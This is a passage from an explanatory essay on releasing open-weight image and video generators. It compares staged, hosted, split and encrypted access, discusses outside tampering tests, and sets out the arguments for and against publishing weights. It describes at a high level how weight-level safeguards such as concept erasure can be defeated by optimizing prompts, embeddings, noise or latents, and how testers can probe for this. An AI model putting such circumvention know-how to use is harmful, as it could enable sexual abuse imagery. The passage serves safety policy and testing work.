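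Sites could also ask more of the developers whose models they host. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safety information about ten popular open-weight video generators and wrote to all ten developers. They found some mention of filtering sexual content for two models and some mention of testing for such content for two, but no mention of unlearning, staged release or tests under fine-tuning for any of the ten. The developers may have done more than they published, but hosting sites and users have no way to know.

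### Ways to release a model

Casper and colleagues stress that there are many choices between keeping a model closed and publishing it. The table compares five policies, which a developer or host can combine.

| Policy | What it offers | Main weakness | Effect on inference-time optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | Immediate access for everyone | No recall | Leaves only the weight-level safeguards |
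| Staged access | Time to watch real use and fix problems | Control ends when the weights are public | Limits it until then |
| Hosted access only | Filters, records, suspensions and corrections | Users depend on the provider | Limits the inputs and the number of attempts |
| Release after outside tampering tests | Evidence of how the safeguards fail | Depends on what the testers try | Can measure it before release |
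| Screening by hosting sites | Removal of specialized models | Misses private use and sharing | None on an unmodified model |

Staged access can begin with a small group of testers, or with a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. The developer can then see how people use the model and add safeguards before publishing it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged access is harder for academics and small companies than for large ones.

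A hosted trial mostly shows a developer what people do with prompts. To learn whether safeguards survive when someone optimizes the noise or internal states, the developer would have to test this itself or share the weights confidentially with trusted testers.

A developer can also split the model so that part runs on the user's device and the rest on a server. The user can't directly change the internal states of the server's part, and the developer can still cut off access. But with a diffusion model, the device and server must communicate at every sampling step, which slows generation. Casper and colleagues add that a user might be able to reconstruct the server's part, and that researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for large models.

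Encrypting the weights so that they work only with developer-approved inputs is further from being practical. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion.

Hosted access gives the provider the most control over inference-time optimization, because the provider decides which inputs a customer can vary. Customers can still search over prompts, so the provider also needs output filters and limits on use. The Grok episode shows that this control is of little use if the provider doesn't exercise it.

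Of the policies in the table, only outside testing can show a developer in advance how a published model will fare against such a search. The tests have to include that kind of search, though, and only one of TamperBench's nine does. To test an image generator properly, testers would erase harmless concepts with the method the developer used on the dangerous ones, then vary the prompts, embeddings, starting noise and latents separately. The developer should decide beforehand what result would stop the release.

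### The arguments over openness

Supporters of publishing weights cite research, access and the distribution of power. Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models significantly benefit research, transparency and reproducibility. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outside scrutiny has also exposed many of the weaknesses in concept erasure. Running a model at home keeps personal data away from companies.

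Advocates also worry about who would control AI if only a few companies held the best models. Kamachee and colleagues blame some open releases for foreseeable harm, but say this doesn't make open-weight models harmful overall, and they list the "de-concentration of power" among the models' benefits. They add that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual content as to make NCII, so restrictions can also limit lawful expression.

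In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face among the companies that favour openness, and Anthropic and OpenAI among those that favour closed frontier models. OpenAI has nonetheless released the weights of gpt-oss while keeping its strongest models closed.

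The first argument for restraint is that developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models "come with no undo button" and warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. It calls for openness "grounded in demonstrated safety" instead of a single rule for every model. Kamachee and colleagues focus on harm that has already happened. They argue that developers foreseeably contribute to it when they train realistic video generators without effective filtering and publish the weights without sufficient safeguards.

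Many advocates of openness support testing, and many advocates of restraint oppose a ban. They differ mainly over who has to produce the evidence. If critics have to show that a release adds to the harm, most releases will go ahead, because the private use of a downloaded model is hard to observe. If developers have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, US law forbids the most direct test of whether it can produce CSAM.

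It seems fair to expect more from the developer, who has the weights, the training records and the chance to test the model before anyone else can download it. A developer can't prove that no search will ever succeed, but it can publish how the model's safeguards performed against searches for harmless concepts, and offer the model only as a hosted service if they failed badly. A small developer could ask an outside laboratory to run the tests, although the cost might discourage some useful releases. Lighter testing would be reasonable for a model that adds little to what people can already do.
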